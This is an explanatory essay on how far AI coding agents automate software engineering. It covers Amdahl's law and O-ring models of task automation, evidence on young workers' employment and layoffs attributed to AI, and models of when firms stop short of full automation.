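# When AI does most but not all of a skilled engineer's job

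## The job, its tasks and the stages between partial and full automation

Software engineers design, build and maintain computer programs. Since 2025 AI systems have taken over a growing part of that work, mostly in the form of coding agents, which are language models that can read a body of code, change it, run it and try again when something fails. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still has engineers, although Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

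Partial automation is a state in which AI does some of a job's work and people do, direct or check the rest. Under full automation, the work would reach the required standard with no human labour. The length of time between AI doing most of the job and AI doing all of it matters to engineers and their employers, and to anyone forecasting AI, since engineers build the next AI systems. But "most of the job" can mean several things, and AI can reach them years apart.

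### What a software engineer does

Labour economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, units of work that an employer can give to either a person or a machine. Suppose an online shop wants to let its customers pay in instalments. Someone decides whether the feature is worth having and what should happen when a customer misses a payment. An engineer then designs it (which parts of the existing system it touches, where the payment records go), writes the code and tests it. A colleague reads the change before it joins the shared code (code review). The team then deploys the feature to the machines that customers use, and someone operates it by watching it run and finding out what went wrong when it stops. All of this takes coordination with other teams, the payment provider and probably a lawyer.

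Official descriptions of the job are just as broad. O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 17 tasks for software developers. Three involve writing or changing code. Six consist of conferring, consulting, supervising or training, and the rest include analysing what users need, setting performance standards and monitoring equipment.

Estimates of how engineers divide their time depend heavily on how each task is defined. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports how 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States said they had spent their last five working days, based on a list of 16 activities. Coding took about 11% of the week, slightly less than communication and meetings at 12%. Debugging (finding and fixing faults) took 9%, design 6% and code review 5%. The coding figure is low partly because the list has separate entries for debugging,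 refactoring (tidying up code without changing what it does) and writing tests. The survey also had a response rate of 8%, relied on people's own estimates, and took place during a security drive at the company.

*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) found a higher share of time spent writing code in a much smaller group, 21 developers at the software company SAP. They reported spending 29% of a regular week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on the use of AI agents in software development, cites a survey in which coding, defined to include debugging and refactoring, takes more than 60% of working time. A machine that wrote code perfectly could therefore save anywhere from about a tenth to well over half of the week, depending on what counts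 as writing code.

The mix of tasks also changes with seniority. In Anthropic's account of its own staff, the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on, e.g. what the team should build next quarter. Counting code captures hardly any of that work.

### Ninety per cent of what?

A statement such as "AI does 90% of software engineering" has no definite meaning unless the speaker says what the 90% is a share of. The usual choices are lines of code, tasks, working hours and economic value.

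The share of an engineer's job that AI does can vary widely depending on whether it is measured in lines of code, tasks, hours or value. Suppose an engineer has ten tasks to do in a 40-hour week. Nine are small features that would take two hours each and come to 600 lines of code in total. The tenth is an intermittent fault in the payment system, which takes 22 hours to track down and three lines to fix. If AI does the nine features and the engineer fixes the fault, AI has written 99.5% of the lines and completed 90% of the tasks, but has taken over only 45% of the hours. Its share of the value could be even lower if the company was losing sales every time the fault appeared.

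Each measure has a weakness. Lines of code are easy to count, but a line in a routine form counts as much as the line that stops a data leak, and wordy code inflates an AI system's share. A count of tasks depends on how finely someone divides the work. Hours come closest to what an employer pays for, provided they are the hours the work would have taken without AI, since an engineer's current hours already leave out the work AI has taken over. Value is what people ultimately care about, but it is the hardest to assign to a single task, because even a well-built feature is worth very little if nobody wanted it.

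### Amodei's stages

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separated several of these meanings in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential*, published with a transcript. Amodei had earlier predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, and he complained that people had heard this as a prediction that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He set out a spectrum instead:

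1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes 100% of the lines of code.
3. AI does 90% of end-to-end tasks, including compiling, setting up computing environments, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does 100% of the tasks that software engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

The first two stages are measured in lines of code and the next two in tasks, while the last is about the labour market. Amodei called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion" and said that Anthropic had already met it. He saw a large difference in productivity between AI writing 90% of the code and writing all of it. He argued that engineers would not necessarily be out of work even at the fourth stage, since there would be new, higher-level things for them to do, such as managing, but he does expect the fifth stage to come.

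The word "today's" in the fourth stage fixes the list of tasks at a particular date, so AI could complete the whole list while engineers spend their days on other work. Whether that would count as full automation depends on whether the new work still belongs to the same job.

Patel and Amodei also disagreed about what the job currently includes. Patel suggested that an engineer's work can include writing long memos about the company's direction. Amodei replied that such memos are the company's job, not the software engineer's, though he accepted that design documents are part of the engineer's job. A narrower definition of the job puts AI closer to doing 100% of it. On O*NET's list, however, developers also analyse user needs, consult customers and help decide what to build, so a forecast that leaves out this work covers only part of the job.

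Patel objected mainly to using lines of code as a measure. A compiler translates the code an engineer writes into instructions a processor can carry out. Patel pointed out that, in that sense, compilers already write all the lines of software, and that the share of lines a machine writes doesn't measure the gain in productivity. Amodei agreed.

The objection is valid against the measure, but it does not show that AI will affect engineers as compilers did. A compiler needs a complete and exact program, so the person who writes it makes every decision about what the software should do. A coding agent accepts a request in ordinary language and makes many of those decisions itself. Neither the history of compilers nor a count of lines shows how many of them it can make without a person checking.

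In the same interview, Amodei guessed that coding models were speeding up AI development at laboratories like his own by perhaps 15% to 20% in total, up from about 5% six months before. He offered the figure loosely, but by his estimate the company he runs, where AI wrote at least 90% of the code, was moving only about a fifth faster. He expected the gain to keep growing, and he cited Amdahl's law to explain why everything that still slows the process has to be removed.

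### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computer hardware. Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, argued against connecting many processors together as the way to make computing faster. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary use managed data, and this work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He thought a specialised machine might halve this work but was unlikely to cut it to a third. He calculated that the remaining work would limit the whole system to between five and seven times its original speed, however many processors handled the rest.

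The original paper contains no equations. The usual modern form is:

**speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If the whole job used to take 1 unit of time, the unimproved part still takes 1 − *p*, and the improved part now takes *p*/*s*. The speed-up is the old total time divided by the new. As *s* grows, the improved part's time approaches zero, and the speed-up approaches but never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*).

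Applied to a job, the formula uses human working time per unit of output and treats AI's running time as negligible. If an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code, close to the SAP figure, and AI removes 90% of that time, then *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 10. The week's work now takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of a week, so the engineer is about 1.37 times as fast. Removing the rest of the coding time would raise this only to 1/0.7, or 1.43. With the Microsoft share of 11%, the same AI gives a speed-up of 1.1, and with a broad share of 60% it gives 2.2. By the same formula, Amodei's 15% to 20% speed-up corresponds to saving between 13% and 17% of the original hours, which is compatible with AI writing nearly all of the code.

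Now suppose that AI takes over 90% of *all* the hours, including meetings and debugging. People still work 10% of the original hours, and their output per hour is 10 times higher. But they also have new work, because somebody has to tell the AI what to do and check its work. If this supervision takes another 10% of the original hours, people work 20% in total, and the speed-up falls from 10 to 5.

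*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models this extra work. It treats a task as a long series of small decisions and divides human effort into specifying what is wanted, verifying the output, correcting errors and breaking the task into pieces an agent can handle. In one simulation, only 10% of the decisions were new to the agent, so a person had to spell them out. Spelling them out took 0.1 units of effort per decision on average, but total human effort came to 0.38 units, mostly because of the time spent correcting mistakes. Liang chose these parameters rather than measuring them in a workplace. The model also assumes that checking effort grows in proportion to output, though Liang concedes that this may not hold where automated tests do the checking.

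In the third case only 1% of the original hours remain, so the speed-up is 100-fold. Going from 90% to 99% automation therefore multiplies output per hour by ten, as much as the first 90% did. The table gives some intermediate points, with and without supervision.

| Original hours that people still work | Speed-up without supervision | Speed-up if supervision adds 10% of the original hours |
|---|---|---|
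| 50% | 2 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 |
| 5% | 20 | 6.7 |
| 1% | 100 | 9.1 |

This is why the last few percent of automation matter more than their size suggests. Going from 50% to 51% automation raises the speed-up from 2x to 2.04x, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50x to 100x. But these large gains require supervision to shrink too. If supervision still takes 10% of the original hours, the speed-up can't exceed 10x, even if the AI does the rest of the job.

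Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but a real team's workload changes. When code becomes easier to produce, people ask for more of it, so output can increase greatly even if the team would finish its old workload only modestly faster. The human part of the work can grow too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more code, and that the company regards this as a textbook example of Amdahl's law. It is slightly worse than the textbook case, because there the part that isn't sped up stays the same size, while at Anthropic the amount of code to review grew.

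### What the evidence has to settle

To estimate how long the interval will last, we need to know how many of an engineer's former hours AI has taken over, in ordinary software firms as well as in AI laboratories. We also need to know how many hours specifying and checking add, and whether that number falls as the systems become more reliable. If engineers fill the time they save with new tasks, we need to know whether AI then takes over those tasks too, and how quickly. We can't get these figures from the share of a company's code that AI writes.

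It also matters whether the remaining tasks resemble the ones that AI already does or are of a harder kind. Amdahl wrote, on the equivalent question about computers, that it is difficult at any given time to foresee how engineers will get past the existing bottlenecks: "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." He also noted that they had got past the earlier ones.

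## Engineers' pay and employment while some tasks remain human

When AI does most of an engineer's tasks, the remaining tasks could make up a better-paid job, or a smaller one that fewer people are employed to do. Economists have modeled both outcomes. The result depends partly on how the tasks are linked and partly on how much more software people buy once it is cheaper.

### Displacement and reinstatement

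In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans summarises a 2019 framework by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The displacement effect is the loss of human work when machines take over tasks people used to do. The reinstatement effect is the gain in such work when a technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Higher productivity can also raise the demand for labour, because cheaper products sell in larger quantities.

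In software, an agent that writes tests displaces the engineer who used to write them. The new work of instructing and checking the agent counts as reinstatement as long as people do it better than another agent would. The framework doesn't determine in advance which effect is larger, and the new work may go to different people. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, note that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that didn't exist in 1940, but that factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers.

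To estimate which jobs AI might affect, researchers often rate whether it could speed up each task in an occupation, then combine the ratings into a measure of "exposure". *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay from the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, objects that this treats the tasks as separable, as if automating one had no effect on the value of the others. Code that half works, for example, isn't worth half as much as code that works. Because tasks like these are complements, the effect of automating several of them can't be found by adding up the effects of automating each one alone.

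### The O-ring model

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model of production in which every step has to go well. He named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies his idea to a single job when machines can take over part of it.

A worker has *h* hours to divide among *n* tasks. The quality of each task is *a* times the hours spent on it, where *a* is the worker's productivity, and the job's output is all the qualities multiplied together. The firm can also pay *r* to rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, *θ*. The worker then divides the *h* hours among the other tasks.

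With no machines, the worker does best by spending *h*/*n* hours on each task. If the firm automates *k* tasks, each remaining task gets *h*/(*n* − *k*) hours, so:

**output = θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)**

Machines raise output if they bring it above its original level, (*a* × *h*/*n*)^*n*. As long as some tasks remain human, machines that are at least as good as the worker used to be always raise output. Slightly worse machines can too, because the worker now does the remaining tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

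Suppose an engineer has ten tasks and ten hours, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the ten qualities. Machines work at quality 1 and cost nothing. If they take over five tasks, the engineer can spend two hours on each of the other five, and output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32.

| Tasks left to the engineer | Hours for each | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
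| 9 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 39 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | none | 1 |

One of the three results Gans and Goldfarb draw from the model is that considering tasks separately is misleading, because automating one changes the return on automating the others. In the example, the first task the firm automates adds 1.6 to output, while the fifth adds 10.6.

They also find that firms may have to adopt machines in bundles, even if the machines improve gradually. Suppose each machine in the example costs 3 units of output to rent. Automating one task would lose money. Automating two would also lose money, because it adds 5 to output and costs 6 in rent. Automating six would be profitable, because it adds 38 and costs 18. A firm that tried one machine at a time could therefore conclude that none was worth renting.

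They also find that a worker's income can rise under partial automation, because automation raises the value of the remaining bottleneck tasks. An hour spent finding a fault in the payment system is worth more if the rest of the shop's software is good.

### How much depends on the formula

The example is a special case of the model that Imas's essay describes, with *n* and *h* set to 10, *a* and *θ* to 1, and *r* to 0. It keeps the paper's basic structure, in which qualities multiply and both the amount of time and the quality of the machines are fixed. But the particular numbers come from assumptions that software engineering may not satisfy.

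The gain depends on how much quality improves with time. If quality rises only with the square root of the hours, output with five tasks left is 5.7 instead of 32. Quality may also have a ceiling, since extra hours may add nothing to code that already does its job. If no task can exceed a quality of 1, the engineer gains nothing by spending longer on the remaining tasks. The five tasks then take five hours, so the engineer can do the whole job twice in a day, the same speed-up of 2 as under Amdahl's law.

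The fall towards the end of the table depends on the quality of the machines. When four tasks remain, automating another replaces work of quality 2.5 with work of quality 1, and the extra time for the other three doesn't make up for the loss. A firm that cared only about output would stop at four. It would automate the last task only when a machine matched an engineer spending all ten hours on it, which in this example takes a quality of 10. Better machines would move the peak towards fewer human tasks.

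Output returns to 1 in the last row, but this doesn't mean that full automation would put the software industry back where it started. The O-ring example measures what the firm gets from a single run of the job. Since nobody is working, a firm with free machines could run the whole job a thousand times over. Amdahl's law measures output per human hour, which has no limit at this point.

*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, finds a different pattern because it assumes that doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Under this assumption, workers may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related ones has little or no effect on output, while automating the rest has a larger effect. This may apply to engineers if they need to write some of the code to review the rest well.

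Partial and full automation can have opposite effects on the demand for human work. This conclusion depends less on the formula than the other conclusions do. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) reaches it with a model of the whole economy, in which demand for people to do the remaining steps of a complex task rises when machines take over some of the steps, but falls once machines take over the remaining steps too.

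*Automation Enables Specialization* also provides some direct evidence for the focus mechanism, in which workers put more effort into the tasks that machines leave them. It reports a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan the shopping and collect the payment. When they scanned faster, they took longer to collect payments. Because cashiers have only two main tasks, these results are a poor guide to the size of any such effect in software.

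Engineers whose pay is rising may get little warning that full automation is close. Imas imagines a task that would cost a firm $10 million to automate. The firm has much more reason to invest if this is the worker's only remaining task, because it then saves the whole wage. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to employ someone after spending the money. A reader commenting on Imas's essay concludes that workers in such jobs could become more and more valuable until the job suddenly disappears. Gans is more cautious, and considers the effect on wages harder to predict once full automation is a credible option, because the worker may contribute more than ever but the firm also has a better alternative.

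### Expert and inexpert tasks

Pay also depends on how many other people could do the remaining tasks. Autor and Thompson compare two occupations whose routine work computers took over during the past four decades. Accounting software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do that work, and the clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Scanners and stock-management systems took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing, which had needed training, and left them mainly counting and stocking. Many more people could do that work, and wages fell by 13% while employment grew by 175%.

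Online retail created a lot of warehouse work over the same period, so comparing the two kinds of clerk isn't enough to prove the point. Autor and Thompson also analysed 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, measuring the expertise a task needs by how specialised the words in its description are. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18% and its employment tended to fall. The number of tasks had a separate effect, as occupations that lost tasks tended to lose both pay and jobs.

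Whether a task requires expertise depends on who is doing it. Routine debugging and standard code are the easy part of a senior engineer's job, so AI that does them leaves more time for architecture and design. For a junior engineer, writing working code was the expert part. Autor and Thompson therefore expect pay to rise for senior engineers and fall at entry level. They think entry-level employment might grow as the field draws people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills. They see a training problem, since firms can't all hire people who gained their experience elsewhere, but they expect arrangements like apprenticeships to fill the gap.

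### Firms can redraw the job

All of this assumes that the boundaries between jobs stay fixed, but a firm that automates part of a job can redistribute the rest. Gans gives the example of a radiologist who classifies images and consults other doctors. If AI starts reading the images, the hospital could combine consulting and supervising the AI model in one broad job. It could also split the work between a senior clinician and a specialist who monitors the model. The two arrangements reward different skills, even though AI has taken over the same task in both.

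Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models where firms draw the boundaries between jobs. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so a firm that adds easier tasks to the job pays expert rates for them. If the firm gives the easier tasks to someone else, that person has to reconstruct what the expert already knew. Automation splits a job when the machine has standard interfaces, because then anyone can take over from it. It tends to widen the job when running the machine requires knowledge that the current jobholder has.

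A coding agent working on a large codebase probably needs someone who knows the codebase well. If so, senior engineers may take on work they used to hand to juniors, because explaining it to an agent is no harder than explaining it to a colleague. Gans finds that keeping a top job's tasks together can preserve that job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. He also finds that AI can lead firms to rearrange jobs without automating anything, if it reduces the knowledge lost when one person hands work to another.

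### Demand and headcount

Whether a firm employs more or fewer engineers also depends on how strongly its customers respond to price. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, measures this response. If *e* is 0.5, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 0.5%.

Suppose that the labour needed for a unit of software falls tenfold, that its price falls tenfold as well, and that engineers' wages stay the same. Customers buy 10^*e* times as much software, and each unit takes a tenth of the labour. Employment therefore changes by a factor of:

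**10^e / 10 = 10^(e − 1)**

| Price elasticity of demand | Software sold, compared with before | Engineers employed for every 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 316 |

Each engineer is ten times as productive in every row, so the same technology could eliminate two thirds of the jobs or triple them. Even an accurate measure of what AI can do is therefore not enough to forecast employment.

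The calculation also assumes that the price falls in proportion to labour costs, which happens only if labour is the only cost and competition passes the full saving on to customers. If engineers' wages make up half the price and the other half doesn't change, a tenfold saving on labour cuts the price by only 45%. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy about 2.5 times as much, and employment falls from 100 engineers to about 25. Employment would hold steady only at an elasticity of about 3.9. The common rule that jobs grow whenever elasticity is above 1 is therefore too optimistic for products where engineers' pay is a small part of the price.

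A tenfold change is also far larger than what has happened so far. The top of Amodei's range for AI laboratories is a 20% speedup. If software firms in general sped up that much, replacing 10 with 1.2 in the formula would give 9% fewer engineers at an elasticity of 0.5 and 10% more at 1.5. Either change would be hard to detect in a labour market that was also reacting to interest rates, remote work and the end of the pandemic.

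### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked employment in records from the US payroll company ADP. Their main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms the records cover continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, using ratings of how much of each task a language model could do, and divided them into five groups.

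The researchers found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

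The 19% gap covers all of the highly exposed occupations, including software development, so it doesn't measure what has happened to young engineers in particular. A slump in the technology industry can't fully explain the gap, because it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations and technology firms.

Federal Reserve economists estimated that employment of US software engineers as a whole was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI (cited in Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*). Three years of slower growth at that rate would leave employment around 9% lower than it would otherwise have been. The estimate depends on how well the economists modelled employment without AI, and it excludes engineers who have become self-employed.

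The gap among young workers opened mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If employers had been dismissing people to replace them with AI, that rate should have risen.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the payroll records with Anthropic data that classify conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more hand-over use. Among workers over 40, growth was slightly higher in occupations with more collaborative use. The pattern is what one would expect if AI substitutes for beginners and complements experienced staff, but it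 is a correlation across occupations, and the users of one company's product may not be typical.

Autor and Thompson's forecast for juniors fits the evidence less well. They expected lower pay and possibly more jobs, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer jobs and no matching change in base pay. It may be too early to judge, since employers can stop hiring much faster than they can revise their pay scales. The loss of tasks may also have outweighed the lower barrier to entry, or firms may have added juniors' work to the senior job, leaving less demand for beginners even if the work is easier to enter.

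### Rival explanations

Fortune (2026) reports that critics challenged the Stanford findings as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025, and that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations in a version of the sample that goes back to 2018. They compared young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, and then adjusted for other differences between the occupations.

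| What the comparison allows for | Employment gap at ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9 |
| All three | 8, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept growing long after rates had peaked. Education explains about half of it. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, controlling for education alone reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Graduates fill most of the highly exposed jobs, so a general fall in demand for young graduates would look much like an effect of AI. But AI may be one reason demand for graduates has fallen, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the comparison is meant to measure.

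Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out two more weaknesses. Employment in more and less exposed occupations was already moving differently before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. They present their results as descriptive and don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

Remote work is the most developed alternative explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that it makes beginners less attractive to employers because they are harder to supervise and teach at a distance. The jobs that can be done from home are also largely the ones that AI can help with. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, and software developers are near the top of both.

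Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. When they analysed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, each predicted a similar fall in hiring of juniors. The junior share of new hires was around 5 percentage points lower by 2025 for an increase of two standard deviations in either. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually advertised remote work in 2021 and 2022 also later hired a smaller share of juniors.

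The timing also supports their argument. The newsletter post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share of new hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI could hardly have caused that part of the decline.

Temple University (2026) describes a separate study by the economist Joshua Mask, who found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work were earning less than other new workers. He found no consistent negative effect in occupations exposed to AI. The article also reports that entry-level jobs fell from 43.4% of postings on the job site ZipRecruiter in March 2023 to 38.6% in March 2026. Those figures cover all kinds of work, so they can't be used to separate the effect of AI from that of remote work.

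Remote work has not replaced AI as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap fell only from 18 points to 15. The two teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. Lambert and Schindler studied the junior *share* of hiring, which can fall when a firm hires more senior people, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted how many young people had jobs. Their data also run to June 2026, whereas the hiring records end in 2025, early in the spread of coding agents.

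Peter Cappelli, a management professor who has seen juniors suffer when senior colleagues stay at home, told Fortune (2026) that the paper didn't convince him because it measured both remote work and AI so indirectly. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market. Remote work probably started the decline in junior hiring and AI has probably added to it since, but it is still unclear by how much.

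### Layoffs attributed to AI

Some companies have said that AI allowed them to cut staff. Narayanan and Kapoor examined three prominent cases from 2026 and concluded that AI was not the real reason in any of them.

In February the payments company Block announced it would lay off 4,000 people. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made smaller teams possible, citing model improvements in late 2025. But Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist there wrote that she had seen very limited productivity gains from AI.

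Snap, the company behind Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive gave AI as the main reason and said that it generated 65% of the company's new code. The cuts came after an activist investor demanded savings, and about 150 of the jobs were in a single division that works on augmented reality. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI had been the cause, the layoffs would have affected programmers throughout the company.

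Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software, announced 3,000 job cuts in May together with deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The press linked the cuts to the deals, but the chief executive said none of the cuts had to do with AI. He said they targeted management layers and roles that mainly involved coordination.

The evidence is strongest for Intuit, which itself denied the connection. Block and Snap are less clear, because a company that needs to save money may also believe that AI will let it manage with fewer people. Financial pressure explains why they wanted to cut costs, but it doesn't rule out that AI influenced how many jobs they cut or which ones.

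In March 2025 New York State added a box to its mass-layoff notices for companies to tick if AI was involved. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one company, the coffee maker Nespresso, had ticked it, for 46 of the about 25,000 workers in the state who had lost their jobs in such layoffs. Companies fill in the form themselves, so some may have left the box blank to avoid attention. But in a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it was received better than financial trouble.

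There is good reason to doubt the stories of mass layoffs, but AI could still be reducing the number of engineering jobs, as Narayanan and Kapoor also point out. Layoffs are expensive and lose the engineers' knowledge of the company's systems, whereas a company can make the same reduction within a few years by not replacing people who leave. Narayanan and Kapoor separately predict that AI "won't" replace engineers, based on an argument about which parts of the work are hard to automate.

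### What aggregate data cannot separate

A single employment figure combines effects that may offset each other. Suppose AI has reduced the labour needed for each piece of software by 10%, and the lower price has raised sales enough to employ everyone who would otherwise have lost a job. Total employment in payroll data would then be the same as if AI had had no effect, although the two situations have very different implications for what happens when AI gets better. The Federal Reserve estimate of 3 percentage points a year is also a net figure, so displacement could be larger than that.

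Employment figures also don't separate the effects of AI already in use from the effects of what managers expect it to do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide in which 21% said they had made large cuts to headcount in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. If hiring decisions follow the same pattern, part of the fall in junior hiring reflects expectations about AI, and companies may reverse it if those expectations turn out to be wrong.

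Payroll records can miss changes within a job. Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI to save time on documentation, support tickets and routine debugging, and spends that time improving a tool they enjoy working on. The engineer's pay and recorded hours stay the same, but the job has changed a great deal. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans (2026) shows more formally that jobs with identical payroll records can differ in how many hours people really work and how they divide those hours between tasks. Occupational statistics may also record a loss of engineers when a company moves them into a new role with a different title, even though nobody has left.

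Gans suggests combining exposure ratings with records of how long people spend on each task before and after their employer adopts AI, measures of the quality of the remaining work, and data on vacancies for new specialist roles. For software engineers, the time records would be the most useful, because they would show whether the hours AI saves go into more output, better work on the remaining tasks, or checking the AI's work.

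## Whether partial automation is a passing stage or a lasting arrangement

The O-ring model takes the quality of machines as given, so it can't predict whether machines will eventually take over the last human tasks. Four recent models give different answers. In one, firms stop short of full automation because the last gains in accuracy cost more than they save. In another, AI takes over whole sequences of tasks at once, but a person always checks the result. In a third, based on training data, full automation is possible but may take a very long time. In the fourth, which covers the whole economy, output is almost the same for decades whether or not machines ever take over the final tasks.

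### The cost of accuracy

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model a firm that chooses how accurate to make an AI system. The framework treats a task as a set of classification decisions, such as whether a part is defective. The firm starts with an existing model and trains it further on examples of the task. This makes it more accurate, but with diminishing returns. The firm's cost is:

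**cost = c_F + c_D × D + c_T × M × T + c_I × I**

Here *D* is the number of training examples, *M* the size of the model, *T* the number of training steps and *I* the computing time needed to run the finished system. The fixed cost *c_F* covers the engineers who build and maintain the system, about $3.49 million over five years. The other *c* terms are prices. *M* and *T* are multiplied because each training step takes more computation in a larger model.

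The benefit of automation is the labour it saves, which Li and colleagues measure by how much uncertainty the AI removes on the way to the required accuracy. They set that accuracy at the level workers achieve now. Each further reduction in uncertainty saves about the same amount of labour but costs more than the one before. The firm stops automating when the next reduction would cost more than it saves, and keeps people for the rest of the work.

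To estimate the cost curve, the researchers trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories. Their published estimates imply that the cheapest way to cut errors from 10% to 1% on a yes-or-no decision is to make the model about four times as large, train it for about eight times as many steps and collect about 70 times as many examples.

| | 10% errors | 1% errors |
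|---|---|---|
| Data and training | about $7,000 | about $260,000 |
| Engineers | $3.49 million | $3.49 million |
| Labour saved, if workers make 1% errors | about 70% | 100% |

Data and training therefore cost about 37 times as much, and the extra spending adds only the last 30% of the labour saving. But the total cost rises by just 7%, because most of it goes on the engineers. A firm with enough of this work to justify the cost of the engineers would usually find most of the extra accuracy worth buying too.

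The dollar amounts are rough. The paper's training price is about 22 times lower than its own listed parameters imply. At the higher price, the cost of data and training rises 28-fold, from about $120,000 to $3.3 million, and the total bill nearly doubles. That would leave much more room for partial automation. The 1% figures are also extrapolations, since the experiments used at most 2,600 examples for decisions between two options.

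Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, using wage data and a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the work. If every firm had to build its own systems, automation would be cost-effective only for tasks that account for 10.8% of the wages and benefits for this work, with 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. If one system could serve everyone in the economy who does the same task, the total would be 99.6%, including 95.8% through full automation.

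The paper presents partial automation as often lasting, but its estimates support this mainly where firms can't share systems. Coding agents are already shared, since an AI laboratory sells the same model to thousands of firms, so they should be closer to the economy-wide case. The main reason they might not be is that each firm has to supply knowledge of its own codebase separately.

How much work is automated also depends on its complexity. In the model, when firms in the same industry share systems, they automate almost all of the visual work of airport security screeners, who on average sort what they see into fewer than ten categories. They automate less than half of the visual work of zoologists, who have to distinguish about 260 kinds of animal, and do not fully automate any of the zoologists' tasks. Finding a fault in a large program looks more like the zoologists' problem. Li and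 colleagues expect their reasoning to extend to language models, but they have tested it only on images.

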